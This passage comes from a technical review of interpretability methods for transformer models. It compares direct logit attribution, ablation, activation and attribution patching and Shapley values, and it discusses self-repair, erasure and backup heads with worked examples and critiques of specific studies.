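A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the final vector shorter. Then σ/σ′ is greater than 1, and the normalisation amplifies everything that is left. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the normalisation scales up to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's direct contribution.

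Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes even raised the correct token's logit, although the head had contributed positively to it.

It is hard to say how much of the repair this rescaling explains in total. Rushing and Nanda report about 30%, but they describe that figure in two ways. They measure rescaling as a share of the head's direct contribution, after setting values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100%. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, which would be a different quantity. They call the figure directional, and that seems the right way to use it.

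The share due to rescaling also depends on which score is used. Rescaling multiplies the score, and a difference between two logits is usually much smaller than a single logit. On the name task, where the difference is 3.56, a 2% rescaling restores only about 0.07. This may be why later studies that used logit differences found so little effect from rescaling. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation scales, the known backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects and became easier to tell apart from other heads.

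The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified is erasure by individual neurons. If a neuron cancels 70% of what a head adds to a logit, ablating the head lowers the logit by only the remaining 30% of that contribution. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the last MLP. The neurons that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Often a few neurons accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the single best neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

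Different neurons did the repair on different prompts. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. So one can't correct a ranking by identifying a head's erasers once and subtracting their effect on every prompt.

Rushing and Nanda still think ablation is usable for finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and partial repair won't push them out of the top group. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed. The argument supports using ablation to select the important components, but gives little support for using it to rank them.

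### When a direct contribution counts erased output

Erasure can make a direct contribution misleading even if nobody ablates anything. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of one first-layer head through a four-layer transformer. At each later point they calculated how much of the head's output was still in the residual stream:

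projection ratio = (stream · head output) / ‖head output‖²

A ratio of 1 means the whole output remains, and 0 means none of it does. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 in the third layer's attention sublayer. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output.

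To test whether this was a response to the first head, the researchers deleted that head's output from what the six heads copy, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. The six heads must therefore read the first head's output and write its negative.

They next projected both onto the difference between the model's top two predictions. The contributions were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70), and the later heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average. A table of direct contributions would show a large positive entry for one head and negative entries for six others, but it would not show that these entries are related.

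The researchers also built four prompts on which the first head seemed important. In one, the model has to complete a sentence about something on the top or bottom shelf of a cupboard, and the head appears to favour "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its direct contribution stayed the same, while the contributions of other heads that had scored highly on the same prompts changed a great deal. The first head produces much the same output whatever the text, and that output happens to favour some words, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose "bottom".

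This last test examines the head's own output, not how the model's final prediction would change without the head. Because that output hardly varies, patching in the output from another prompt would have an effect near zero, with or without erasure. The study covers one head in one very small model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### Does anything switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the picture of a "backup" part as idle until needed is mostly an artefact of ablation. An ablation compares only two states, with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when the component is removed from one that was responding to it in proportion all along.

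They varied the signal gradually instead. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the difference between the verdicts. The researchers moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activation (λ = 1) through the midpoint between the two statements (λ = 0) to the activation for the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much a given downstream unit supported the verdict. A unit that switches on should stay flat and then rise. A unit that responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

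support from the unit = own + γλ

The "own" term doesn't depend on the core. If γ is negative, the unit's support grows as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had slopes that reliably differed from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved with the core. Lines fitted at three settings explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the settings in between, depending on the model. On GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

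This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but the sample favours the theory because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Most of the evidence also comes from one yes-or-no task. The response levelled off once they pushed the core beyond the opposite statement's activation.

The term "counterweight" also covers units that never oppose the right answer. For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −0.5 supports the right answer by 0.5 in the normal run and by 1.5 after a full swap. Most people would call this unit a backup, so the finding doesn't conflict with the growing contributions that Gong and colleagues measured. They also found that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more of the name movers.

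For linear scores, how repair varies with the change in a component's output matters more than what the repair is called. If repair is proportional to that change, the gradient in the intact model already includes it, so a gradient estimate can be accurate even for a component that later layers largely repair. If repair begins only past a threshold, as B's does in the worked example, the gradient misses it. The direct contribution leaves out both kinds of repair.

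Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis, which they call speculative, may explain why standing responses of this kind develop. Under this hypothesis, the stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer corrects what is still missing. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. In support of the hypothesis, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose contribution shrinks when they feed its own output back into its input. The name task's backup heads also move names on other text, and they do so on the task itself if they receive the stream as it was before the name movers acted. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate when heads that do more basic work, such as tracking the previous token, are removed.

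### Which component is responsible?

If removing a component changes little because another takes over, one can defend crediting either component or both. McGrath and colleagues ask whether to credit the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the layers that compensate after its removal. Wang and colleagues think an explanation should include both components. They imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either succeeds. One circuit alone would be enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, but an explanation that named only that one would leave out a circuit the model uses.

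Philosophers call this the problem of overdetermination. By the ordinary test, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. When two causes are each sufficient for the outcome, neither passes the test, which is wrong because something produced the outcome. Ablating one component at a time applies the same test and fails in the same case.

McGrath and colleagues suggest using actual causality, a framework Joseph Halpern set out in a 2016 book of that name. Roughly, a component is a cause if changing it would change the outcome with some other parts of the system held at their actual values. In the worked example, B actually wrote zero. Removing A while holding B at zero lowers the score by the full 3, so A caused that part of the score and B did not. Gong and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the name task. They removed the name movers while holding the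 eight backups at their normal outputs, and the model lost a further 0.57 of the margin.

The result is different for Wang and colleagues' twin circuits because both are active. If one is removed and the other is held at its actual output, the answer is still right. Under Halpern's more recent definition, the two circuits together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

Holding every later component at its actual output is how one measures a direct effect, so the framework's test tends to agree with direct contributions. That is appealing when a backup hides a component's work, but much less so when a later component erases that work. If a component writes x and the eraser writes −x, holding the eraser at −x and removing x changes the output from 0 to −x. The test therefore counts the erased component as a cause of an output it never influenced in practice.

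The best measure of a component's importance depends on what the ranking is for. An engineer who wants to delete one head while keeping the model's performance needs the single-ablation effect, because repair by other components helps maintain that performance. Someone explaining how the model reached an answer needs to know which components were active and whether their output survived. Someone trying to remove a capability needs to identify the backup components as well as the active ones, because the backups can take over if only the active components are removed.

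### Removing components together

Joint ablation exposes redundancy that single ablations hide, as it did for A and B in the worked example. Ye's weight-gradient study uses joint ablations for the same reason. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) built a controlled case by training small transformers to look up values in a list. In all five models, at least two components carried the answer, and removing such components together produced the collapse that the theory predicts. The reported results are the worst among the two or three combinations tried for each model, so they show that collapse can happen but give little evidence about a typical combination.

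Larger models show a similar pattern, but backups may not fully explain it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that read both images and text, on questions where the picture conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one of the heads alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. However, an answer changes only when the total effect passes a threshold, so 21 heads with small individual effects and no backups could produce the same result. Ablating single heads did reduce the margin, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, which suggests that at least part of the pattern is simple addition.

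The compensation could also be merely a reaction to being disturbed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) controlled for this in an image model by comparing real ablations with random disturbances of the same size and position. It found that the compensation depended on what the removed block had been computing.

The obvious difficulty with testing components together is the number of combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Even the 26 heads in the known name circuit have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Their circuit looked nearly complete when they tested random subsets and subsets made up of one type of head. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found subsets that those samples had missed, on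 which the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

Gong and colleagues reduce the computation by fixing the set of heads to remove. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. Testing 141 candidates takes 282 ablated runs plus two reference runs. The method ranked a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation and 50% for chance. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting something specific to the name movers.

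The ranking works less well outside this circuit. It correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researcher also has to know beforehand which set to remove.

Greedy search avoids that requirement but can still miss important components. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that five language models use to copy a web address or IP address from the prompt. One method tested heads individually and kept the best 20. The other, a greedy search, removed heads cumulatively, choosing at each step the head whose removal did the most additional damage. Removing the heads on either list did comparable damage, but only 12% to 20% of all the heads across the two lists appeared on both.

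This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because the design itself lowers the overlap. The cumulative list stopped at ten heads, so it could share at most half of the distinct heads in the two lists when compared with a list of 20. The methods also ranked heads by different measures. But the cumulative search could also miss redundancy, because it considered only the 30 heads with the largest individual effects and so could not find a backup that does nothing until another head fails.

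### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. They offer a way to score each component while taking every combination into account. Start with all components set to zero and restore them one at a time in some order, recording how much the score rises with each. A component's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

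Shapley value of i = average over orders of [score with i and everything restored before it − score with only what came before it]

In the worked example, if E is already in place, restoring A before B adds 3. Restoring it after B adds only 1, because B then stops writing its 2. If A comes before E it adds nothing, because it has no input to amplify. Averaging over all 24 orders gives these values:

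| Component | Direct contribution | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Shapley values add up to the score of 4.7, as direct contributions do, whereas the single drops add up to only 3.7. They also give credit to the dormant backup, B, which the other two measures don't. But they don't rank the components in the order of their direct contributions. A, the largest direct contributor, comes last, while B ties for first although it wrote nothing in the actual run. The values also depend on which components are varied. If E and C stay in place and only A and B are added and removed, A gets 2 and B gets 1.

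Shapley values define importance in another way, as a component's average effect across many damaged versions of the network, most of which never occur. Gong and colleagues contrast this averaging with their own method, which examines one particular failure. Rushing and Nanda's warning about ablation applies more strongly here, because a model with half its heads missing may behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally works.

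Computing Shapley values exactly for 144 heads would mean testing about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Researchers can estimate them by sampling orderings of the heads, but each ordering takes 144 forward passes. A thousand orderings would therefore take 144,000 passes for a single prompt, compared with 144 for patching each head once.

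## Do direct contributions rank components as patching does?

Indirect effects, erasure and self-repair are all reasons to expect direct contributions to differ from measured effects, but finding out by how much requires computing both for the same components. Nadaf did this in two reward models and concluded that direct contributions do not predict causal importance. Other researchers have reported close agreement for attention heads in language models. Both findings could be right, since the components and tasks differ. But Nadaf's result also depends on how the software patches, and there are good reasons to doubt that it measured the effects needed for the comparison.

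### Six pairs of replies

Both of Nadaf's models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, started as Llama language models with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward gives each reply a single score. ArmoRM rates it on 19 objectives and combines the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. The data came from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. Most of the paper's results cover about 695 pairs per model, but the comparison of rankings uses only the first pair in each of three categories.

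For each of those pairs, Nadaf ranked the 64 sublayers by the absolute size of their direct contributions. Nadaf then made a second ranking by noising each sublayer in turn with its activations from the worse reply. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two rankings. Each p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that far from zero if the rankings were unrelated.

| Category | Skywork-Reward | p | ArmoRM | p |
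|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

Four of the six correlations are negative, including the only three with p-values below 0.05. (The paper's caption incorrectly gives these counts as three and two.) The highest correlation is 0.125, so on these pairs a researcher who relied on direct contributions would have learned almost nothing about patching's ranking, or would have been misled.

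The top of the list shows the same mismatch. These are the three leading sublayers for Skywork-Reward on the helpfulness pair, in reward units, with layers numbered from 0 to 31:

| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP 31 (5.60) | MLP 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | MLP 30 (1.90) | MLP 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP 29 (0.91) | Attention 0 (6.09) |

On the correctness pair, the attention sublayers in layers 11 (15.75), 9 (13.94) and 14 (13.03), nearer the middle of the network, had the largest patching effects. The direct contributions were much more uniform. In every category and both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of 200 pairs.

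Three pairs per model is a very small sample. Treated as a random sample, they give a 95% confidence interval for the mean correlation of about −0.73 to 0.21 for Skywork-Reward and about −0.58 to 0.52 for ArmoRM. Each p-value covers the 64 sublayers on one pair, so it doesn't indicate what would happen on other pairs, and only the smallest would survive a standard correction for six tests. Nadaf acknowledges the small sample but considers the conclusion robust because it holds across all six combinations. That seems fair if the conclusion is that one can't assume high agreement, but the six results are not enough to show that the true correlation is negative.

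The sample is presumably small because patching takes half an hour per pair. At that rate, all 200 helpfulness pairs would take 100 hours for one model. Twenty pairs in each category would take about 30 hours and would already be a large improvement.

### Does redundancy explain the result?

Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy in the residual stream. But early layers can have large effects without redundancy, because many later components use their output.

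The claim that parallel paths compensate for late MLPs is harder to defend, because these paths can offset the loss of an MLP only if their output changes when it is removed. Suppose ten components carry the same information and each writes 1 along the output direction. Removing one lowers the score from 10 to 9 unless another component then writes more. MLP 29 has only four later components that could do so, MLP 30 has two, and the last MLP has none.

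The formula that Nadaf gives for the patching effect makes the last-layer check stricter than it would be in an ordinary language model:

patching effect = w · (h − h′)

Here w is the reward head's weight vector, and h and h′ are the final residual vectors in the normal and patched runs. If the patch replaces the last MLP's output m at the final token with m′, nothing else in the final vector changes, so

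patching effect = w·m − w·m′

Without a normalisation term, a near-zero effect has only the two explanations given earlier. Either the inserted output also contributes about 5.60, or the patch never reached the final token. If the software instead uses the model's actual score, the final normalisation adds a term, which could produce a near-zero effect only if it happened to cancel most of the 5.60.

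If the last MLP adds roughly the same amount to every reply's score, the inserted output could contribute about as much as the one it replaces. The MLP would then rank near the top on almost every pair, as it does, without affecting which reply the model prefers. But another of Nadaf's measurements counts against this explanation. Nadaf projected the residual stream after each layer to see where the gap between the two replies' scores forms. In Skywork-Reward, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network, on average. The last few layers therefore supply at least half of the gap on a typical pair, so their outputs must differ between replies.

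The remaining possibility is that the patch missed the final token. This is an inference from Nadaf's formulas and description of the software, not a reported result. Knowing the lengths of the six pairs of replies would largely settle the question.

### Which tokens does the patch reach?

The direct contributions come from the final token alone, whereas the patches cover every position up to the end of the shorter text. Patching the prompt positions changes nothing, because both texts begin with the same prompt and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the whole patching effect comes from positions in the replies.

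If the worse reply is shorter, the patch misses the final token, and only later attention sublayers can carry its effect to that token. The last layer's two sublayers have no attention sublayers after them, MLP 30 has one, and an early sublayer has dozens. For this reason alone, measured effects would tend to shrink with depth. In Skywork-Reward, the largest direct contributions come from the deepest layers, so this patching design could produce a negative correlation between direct contributions and measured effects even in a model with no self-repair.

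If the worse reply is longer, the patch does reach the better reply's final token, but it replaces that token's activation with the one at the same position in the worse reply, which is probably mid-sentence. The measured effect then mixes the difference in quality between the replies with the difference between finishing a reply and being partway through one.

This handling would be right for replies that share a prompt and match token by token, as they do when researchers change a single name or number. Nadaf considers a shared prompt enough, but two freely written answers to the same question rarely match token by token.

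Misalignment may also explain why the early effects are so large. On helpfulness pairs, the average gap between the two replies' scores in Skywork-Reward was 6.4. If the replies were the same length, replacing all of the better reply's activations with the worse reply's would produce the worse reply's score, a change equal to the gap. Replacing only the first MLP's activations changed the score by 30.31, nearly five times the average gap. On the correctness pair, replacing attention sublayer 11's activations had an effect about 3.5 times the average gap for that category.

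Patching one component can have a larger effect than a complete swap if other components normally counteract it. But an effect five times as large suggests that the patch broke the computation instead of moving it towards the worse reply. The first MLP's role in other models makes this plausible. *Successor Heads* (Gould et al., 2023) treats the first MLP's output as a language model's representation of each token, and finds that later attention heads can work directly from it. If the first MLP plays the same role here, the patched model combines one reply's embeddings with the other reply's word representations, often for unrelated words.

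The comparison with 6.4 has a weakness, since that number is an average over 200 pairs and this pair may have had a much larger gap. Nadaf's library includes a version of patching that flags activations far from those in normal runs, which would be a natural way to check, but the comparison of rankings used the ordinary version.

A fairer test would replace each sublayer's output only at the final token, using its output at the other reply's final token, and compare the effect with the difference between the two direct contributions. This would take the same number of forward passes. For the last MLP, the effect and the difference should match almost exactly, which would confirm that the set-up works. Any mismatch in earlier layers would reflect how later components respond. Patching whole sequences as well would show how much influence travels through earlier tokens, which direct contributions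 can't measure.

### Projecting onto the wrong direction

The direct contributions leave out the learned gains of the final normalisation, which can change the ranking. Suppose component P writes (2, 0), component Q writes (0, 1.5), and the reward head gives both coordinates a weight of 1. Without the gains, P contributes 2 and Q contributes 1.5. With gains of 0.5 and 1 for the two coordinates, the contributions become 1 and 1.5 before division by the scale, so Q ranks above P.

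Nadaf calls this a small inconsistency, but also says that all the contributions plus the bias should add up to the model's actual reward, within rounding error, and calls this the library's cleanest test of correctness. Unnormalised projections would pass that test only by chance. Running it on a few replies would show how large the discrepancy is, but not how much the ranking changes.

Another problem is that ArmoRM's score has no single output direction, because the weights on its 19 objectives change with the prompt. Nadaf uses the plain average of the 19 directions, which gives each objective a weight of about 5%. If the model puts 80% of the weight on one objective for some prompt, the contributions are to a score quite different from the one the model produces. The patching formula appears to use the same average direction. If so, the two rankings at least refer to the same quantity,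 but that quantity is not ArmoRM's reward. The near-zero mean for ArmoRM is therefore hard to interpret, and Skywork-Reward provides the better evidence.

The rankings might still disagree under a better design, because direct contributions omit most of what early layers do, while patching includes it. But we can't tell from this study how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the procedure.

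### Close agreement for attention heads

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, needed a substitute for patching that required less compute, and they checked that it worked before relying on it. They studied why language models make human-like mistakes in everyday reasoning. In one example, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model must say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. People and models both do worse on this question when it involves a painting than when it involves a distant city, although the answer is the same.

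They wanted to know which attention heads respond to the relation in the question, such as "north of", and which respond to incidental content, such as the painting. They define a head's response by patching, which means taking the head's activation from a prompt with one word changed, putting it into the run on the original prompt, and measuring the change in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. With 2,730 pairs of prompts, a model with 1,000 heads would need 2.73 million patched runs. To cover 15 models, they estimated the effects from direct contributions instead.

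As a check, they compared the direct contributions with the effects of ablating the same heads on their prompts. They report that the two align very strongly, but note that direct contributions capture only direct effects. This tests the shortcut on the task where they use it, which many studies don't do.

However, they measured the alignment with Pearson correlations, which they plot but don't state in the text. Pearson correlation depends on the sizes of the numbers, so a few large values can dominate it. Suppose one head has a direct contribution of 10 and an ablation effect of 8. Nine others have contributions of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and their effects are the same numbers in reverse order. The Pearson correlation is 0.98, but the Spearman correlation, which depends only on order, is −0.45. Nadaf's data contain a milder case. For ArmoRM on the correctness pair, the Pearson correlation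 was 0.42 (p = 0.0005) and the Spearman correlation was 0.125.

Most attention heads do very little on any given task, so a high Pearson correlation may mean only that both methods find the same few important heads. Finding those heads is often all a researcher needs, but the correlation doesn't show that the methods rank the other heads in the same order.

The check also used an easier comparison than the one the study depends on. Zero ablation removes a head's whole direct contribution, but the scores for relations and content depend on how that contribution changes when one word changes. That change may be much smaller than the contribution, and a modest downstream response could then alter it completely. Agreement on ablation therefore makes agreement on patching more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

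When Studdiford and Lupyan ablated every head in two Gemma 2 models, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in intermediate layers. This makes the reported agreement more surprising, because one would expect much of those heads' influence to pass through later components. If direct contributions predict the effects there too, those heads must either write fairly directly towards the answer or have indirect effects roughly proportional to their direct ones.

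Studdiford and Lupyan also removed the selected heads in groups. Across the 15 models, removing the heads most sensitive to content made answers noticeably less human-like than removing random heads did. Removing the heads most sensitive to relations had about the same effect as removing random ones. They conclude that human-like answers depend more on content than on abstract relations. The result fits that conclusion, but it would look the same if direct contributions were worse at finding the heads that handle relations.

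### Successor heads

Earlier work used direct effects to find individual components, not to rank all of them. Gould and colleagues looked for heads that take an item in a sequence and promote the next one, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Starting with the weights alone, they took the first MLP's output for each token, multiplied it by the matrix that describes what the head copies, and projected the result onto the output directions for the other items in the sequence. They called a head a successor head if the correct next item scored highest for more than half of the tokens tested. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

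This calculation follows a single path through the network and ignores all the others, so it could have picked out heads that rarely matter in practice. To test this, they examined the best successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text. They replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average and looked for prompts where this lowered the correct token's logit more than doing the same to any other head. Incrementing was the most common behaviour on those prompts, although the head also completed acronyms. (The paper's description of the procedure, read literally, would isolate the indirect effect, but this is probably a slip in the wording.)

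That experiment measures only the direct effect, by design, so it can't show whether direct and total effects agree. A separate experiment, which found that successor heads are necessary for continuing numbered lists, is better evidence. By reading a direct path off the weights, the researchers had therefore found components that the model needs for at least one task. The head in Pythia-1.4B is in layer 12 of 24, so a component's direct path can be informative even if the component isn't near the end of the network.

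### Oversized circuits in symbolic regression

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, appear to report another failure of direct contributions, but they tested something else. Their subject is symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The model they studied has an encoder, which turns the data into an internal representation, and a decoder, which writes the formula one symbol at a time. They looked for the encoder components that the model needs in order to produce a given operator.

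For the sine operator, a search that varied many components at once found a circuit of 57 components. With everything else in the encoder replaced by its average activation, the correct symbol was still among the model's top three predictions every time. The paper also tried to build a circuit from what it calls direct logit attribution. This meant ablating each component separately, ranking the components by how much the logit fell, and restoring them in that order to a fully ablated encoder. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all the components before it performed well.

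Direct logit attribution usually means projecting a component's output onto the logits, but this paper's scores are the measured effects of ablating one component at a time. Its conclusion that the method captures correlations rather than causes can't be right, because each score is the result of an intervention. Projection wouldn't have worked anyway. The encoder doesn't add its output to the decoder's residual stream, so the encoder's components can affect the logits only through the decoder's attention, and their direct contributions are zero by construction.

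The experiment still shows a limit of the standard itself, because even a perfect estimate of every single-component effect may be a poor guide to building a circuit. In the four-component example, restoring A while E is still missing adds nothing, because A has no input to amplify. Similarly, if producing a sine requires several components in sequence, restoring most of them may have no effect until the rest are restored too. A researcher who wants a small working circuit therefore has to test combinations, whether the initial ranking comes from projections or from ablations.

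### When direct contributions answer the question better

So far, this section has judged direct contributions by how well they match patching. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that patching would be the wrong standard for their question. They gave language models a few solved examples, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", from which the models had to infer the operation that "?" stands for. They then changed one example to follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points across their two tasks, and by up to 58, even though the correct examples always outnumbered the changed one.

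Jiao and colleagues' analysis suggests that the models process the conflict in two stages, first representing both rules in early and middle layers, then settling on one in late layers. To find the heads that fail in the second stage, they projected each head's output onto the output directions for the two rules and measured how much its preference for the correct rule dropped when one example was wrong. The heads with the largest drops were mostly in late layers.

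The experiment included matching runs with and without the wrong example, so it could have used patching. But patching a clean activation into an early head that detects the conflict would remove the conflict. The answer would improve, so that head would get a high score even though it plays no part in choosing between the rules. A direct contribution instead shows what each head adds to the output given the conflicting evidence it received.

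This is a good argument against using total effects for this question, but not against interventions in general, because path patching straight to the output would also exclude the early heads' indirect influence. The important choice is between direct and total effects, and the projection measures direct effects with less compute.

Jiao and colleagues then tested the selected heads by ablation. Removing the top five, eight or ten improved accuracy on the conflicting examples in all four models, by between 0.9% and 10.3% in relative terms. Removing as many random heads always reduced it, by between 0.4% and 4.9%. The large gains were all in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In the other three, all but one of the gains were 2% or less, which is not much more than the reported error. The contrast with random heads is more convincing than the size of the gains because it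 is consistent.

In one model, 10 of the top 20 heads were the same on a second task, in which the models had to learn the meanings of invented words. Removing heads chosen on that task improved accuracy on the arithmetic task by 3.8% on average. Projections therefore seem to have found heads that help cause the failure, though nobody compared the projection ranking with a ranking by each head's individual effect.

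A direct contribution score credits only the component that writes an output, even when earlier components influenced what it wrote. When the researchers removed a set of early heads that were especially sensitive to the wrong example, the leading late heads' preference for the wrong rule weakened more than when they removed random heads. The early heads were therefore partly responsible for what the late heads wrote. Direct contributions may be enough to show where the final choice goes wrong, but explaining why it goes wrong also requires looking at the early heads.

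### Where agreement is most likely

Depth is probably the best guide to whether the two rankings agree. A last-layer attention head in a standard transformer has only one MLP after it, while the first MLP of a 32-layer model has 62 sublayers after it. Having fewer later components means fewer indirect effects and fewer chances for repair. This fits the measurements in Chinchilla 7B, where projections and ablation effects agreed only in late layers. A correlation over all layers can therefore be low or negative even if the two methods agree well within the late layers. But the methods can also disagree about late components. GPT-2 Small's name movers are late heads with large direct effects, yet removing all three barely changed the model's answer.

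Direct contributions seem more likely to match patching's ranking for attention heads than for whole MLP layers, although the evidence is indirect. Studdiford and Lupyan found agreement for heads and Nadaf found none for sublayers, but the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and methods of intervention. One reason to expect a difference is that an MLP layer's contribution is a sum over thousands of neurons, some of which support the answer while others erase what earlier components wrote. Another is that part of the layer's output may be the same on every input. That part inflates the direct contribution but cancels out when one patches between two prompts. The first-layer head that Janiak and colleagues studied shows that heads can have the same problem.

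Whether direct contributions and patching rank components similarly depends on the task, because a direct contribution covers only the position where the model gives its answer. The rankings are more likely to agree when the deciding step happens at that position, as when a head copies a name or promotes the next number in a list. They are less likely to agree when the model builds up a judgement over a long text, as a reward model does, or when the answer depends on several steps in sequence. A low direct contribution is almost no evidence that a component is unimportant if the component only passes information to other components.

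The intervention has to match the score in position as well as in replacement value, so a test of the projection itself should intervene only at the position where the model gives its answer.

A test that meets these conditions could settle what Nadaf's result means. It would patch only the 16 sublayers in the last eight layers of Skywork-Reward, only at the final token, and compare the effects with the differences in contribution across a few dozen pairs. A clearly positive correlation would mean that the published correlation mostly reflects early layers and misplaced patches. If the correlation stayed near zero or below, later components would have to be compensating on a large scale, which would support the redundancy explanation.

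## Why do gradient estimates miss measured effects?

Gradient estimates include indirect effects, so they often match patching results more closely than direct contributions do. But they can be inaccurate when later layers respond nonlinearly to a patch. The size of the error depends on the type of component, the size of the patch and the model. Reported correlations between gradient estimates and patching results range from almost 0 to 0.98.

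### One backward pass for every component

Attribution patching, the standard procedure for gradient estimates, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, no matter how many components there are. The forward passes store every activation on the clean and contrast prompts. The backward pass starts at the score in one of the two runs and works back towards the input. At each layer, it reuses the gradients from later layers, so one pass covers the whole network.

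Gradient estimates are additive even when measured effects are not. Nanda points out that the estimate for an attention sublayer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and that a head's estimate for a whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position. If patching all the heads in a sublayer together has a different effect from the sum of the effects of patching each head separately, at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

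Nanda compared gradient estimates with patching results on GPT-2 Small's name task. The estimates were close for heads, for the queries, keys and values inside them, and for the outputs of most layers. They were inaccurate for the first MLP and for patches that replaced the whole residual stream at one position. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works for small changes, and replacing the whole stream is a very large one. The first MLP in this model seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so a point halfway between two embeddings may not mean anything, and a linear estimate made at one embedding poorly predicts the effect of switching to the other.

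Nanda also blamed normalisation, which fixes a vector's length and keeps its direction. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the clean vector is (1, 0), the contrast vector is (0, 1), and the score is the first coordinate after normalisation. The patch lowers the score from 1 to 0. The gradient estimate is 0, because slightly reducing the first coordinate only shortens the vector, which normalisation undoes, and slightly increasing the second hardly changes the score. Normalisation can therefore cause errors, but it can't be the main problem with the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, because the estimates were no more accurate in Baroni and colleagues' copy of the model without normalisation.

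Nanda also expected attribution patching to be unreliable when attention weights start very close to 0 or 1, when a behaviour depends on a few MLPs or on many nonlinear steps in sequence, and when an output changes only if two features change together. Patching one component at a time fails in the last case too. Nanda argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails, and proposed using it to find candidate components, not to confirm them. Missing an important component is then much worse than flagging an unimportant one, since a researcher can check the flagged components by patching them.

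### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key measures how well they match. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the positions' value vectors, weighted by these attention weights.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, write out what happens to a gradient as it passes back through the softmax. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j, and let gⱼ be the rate at which the model's score would rise with that weight. Then

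gradient at match value j = sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

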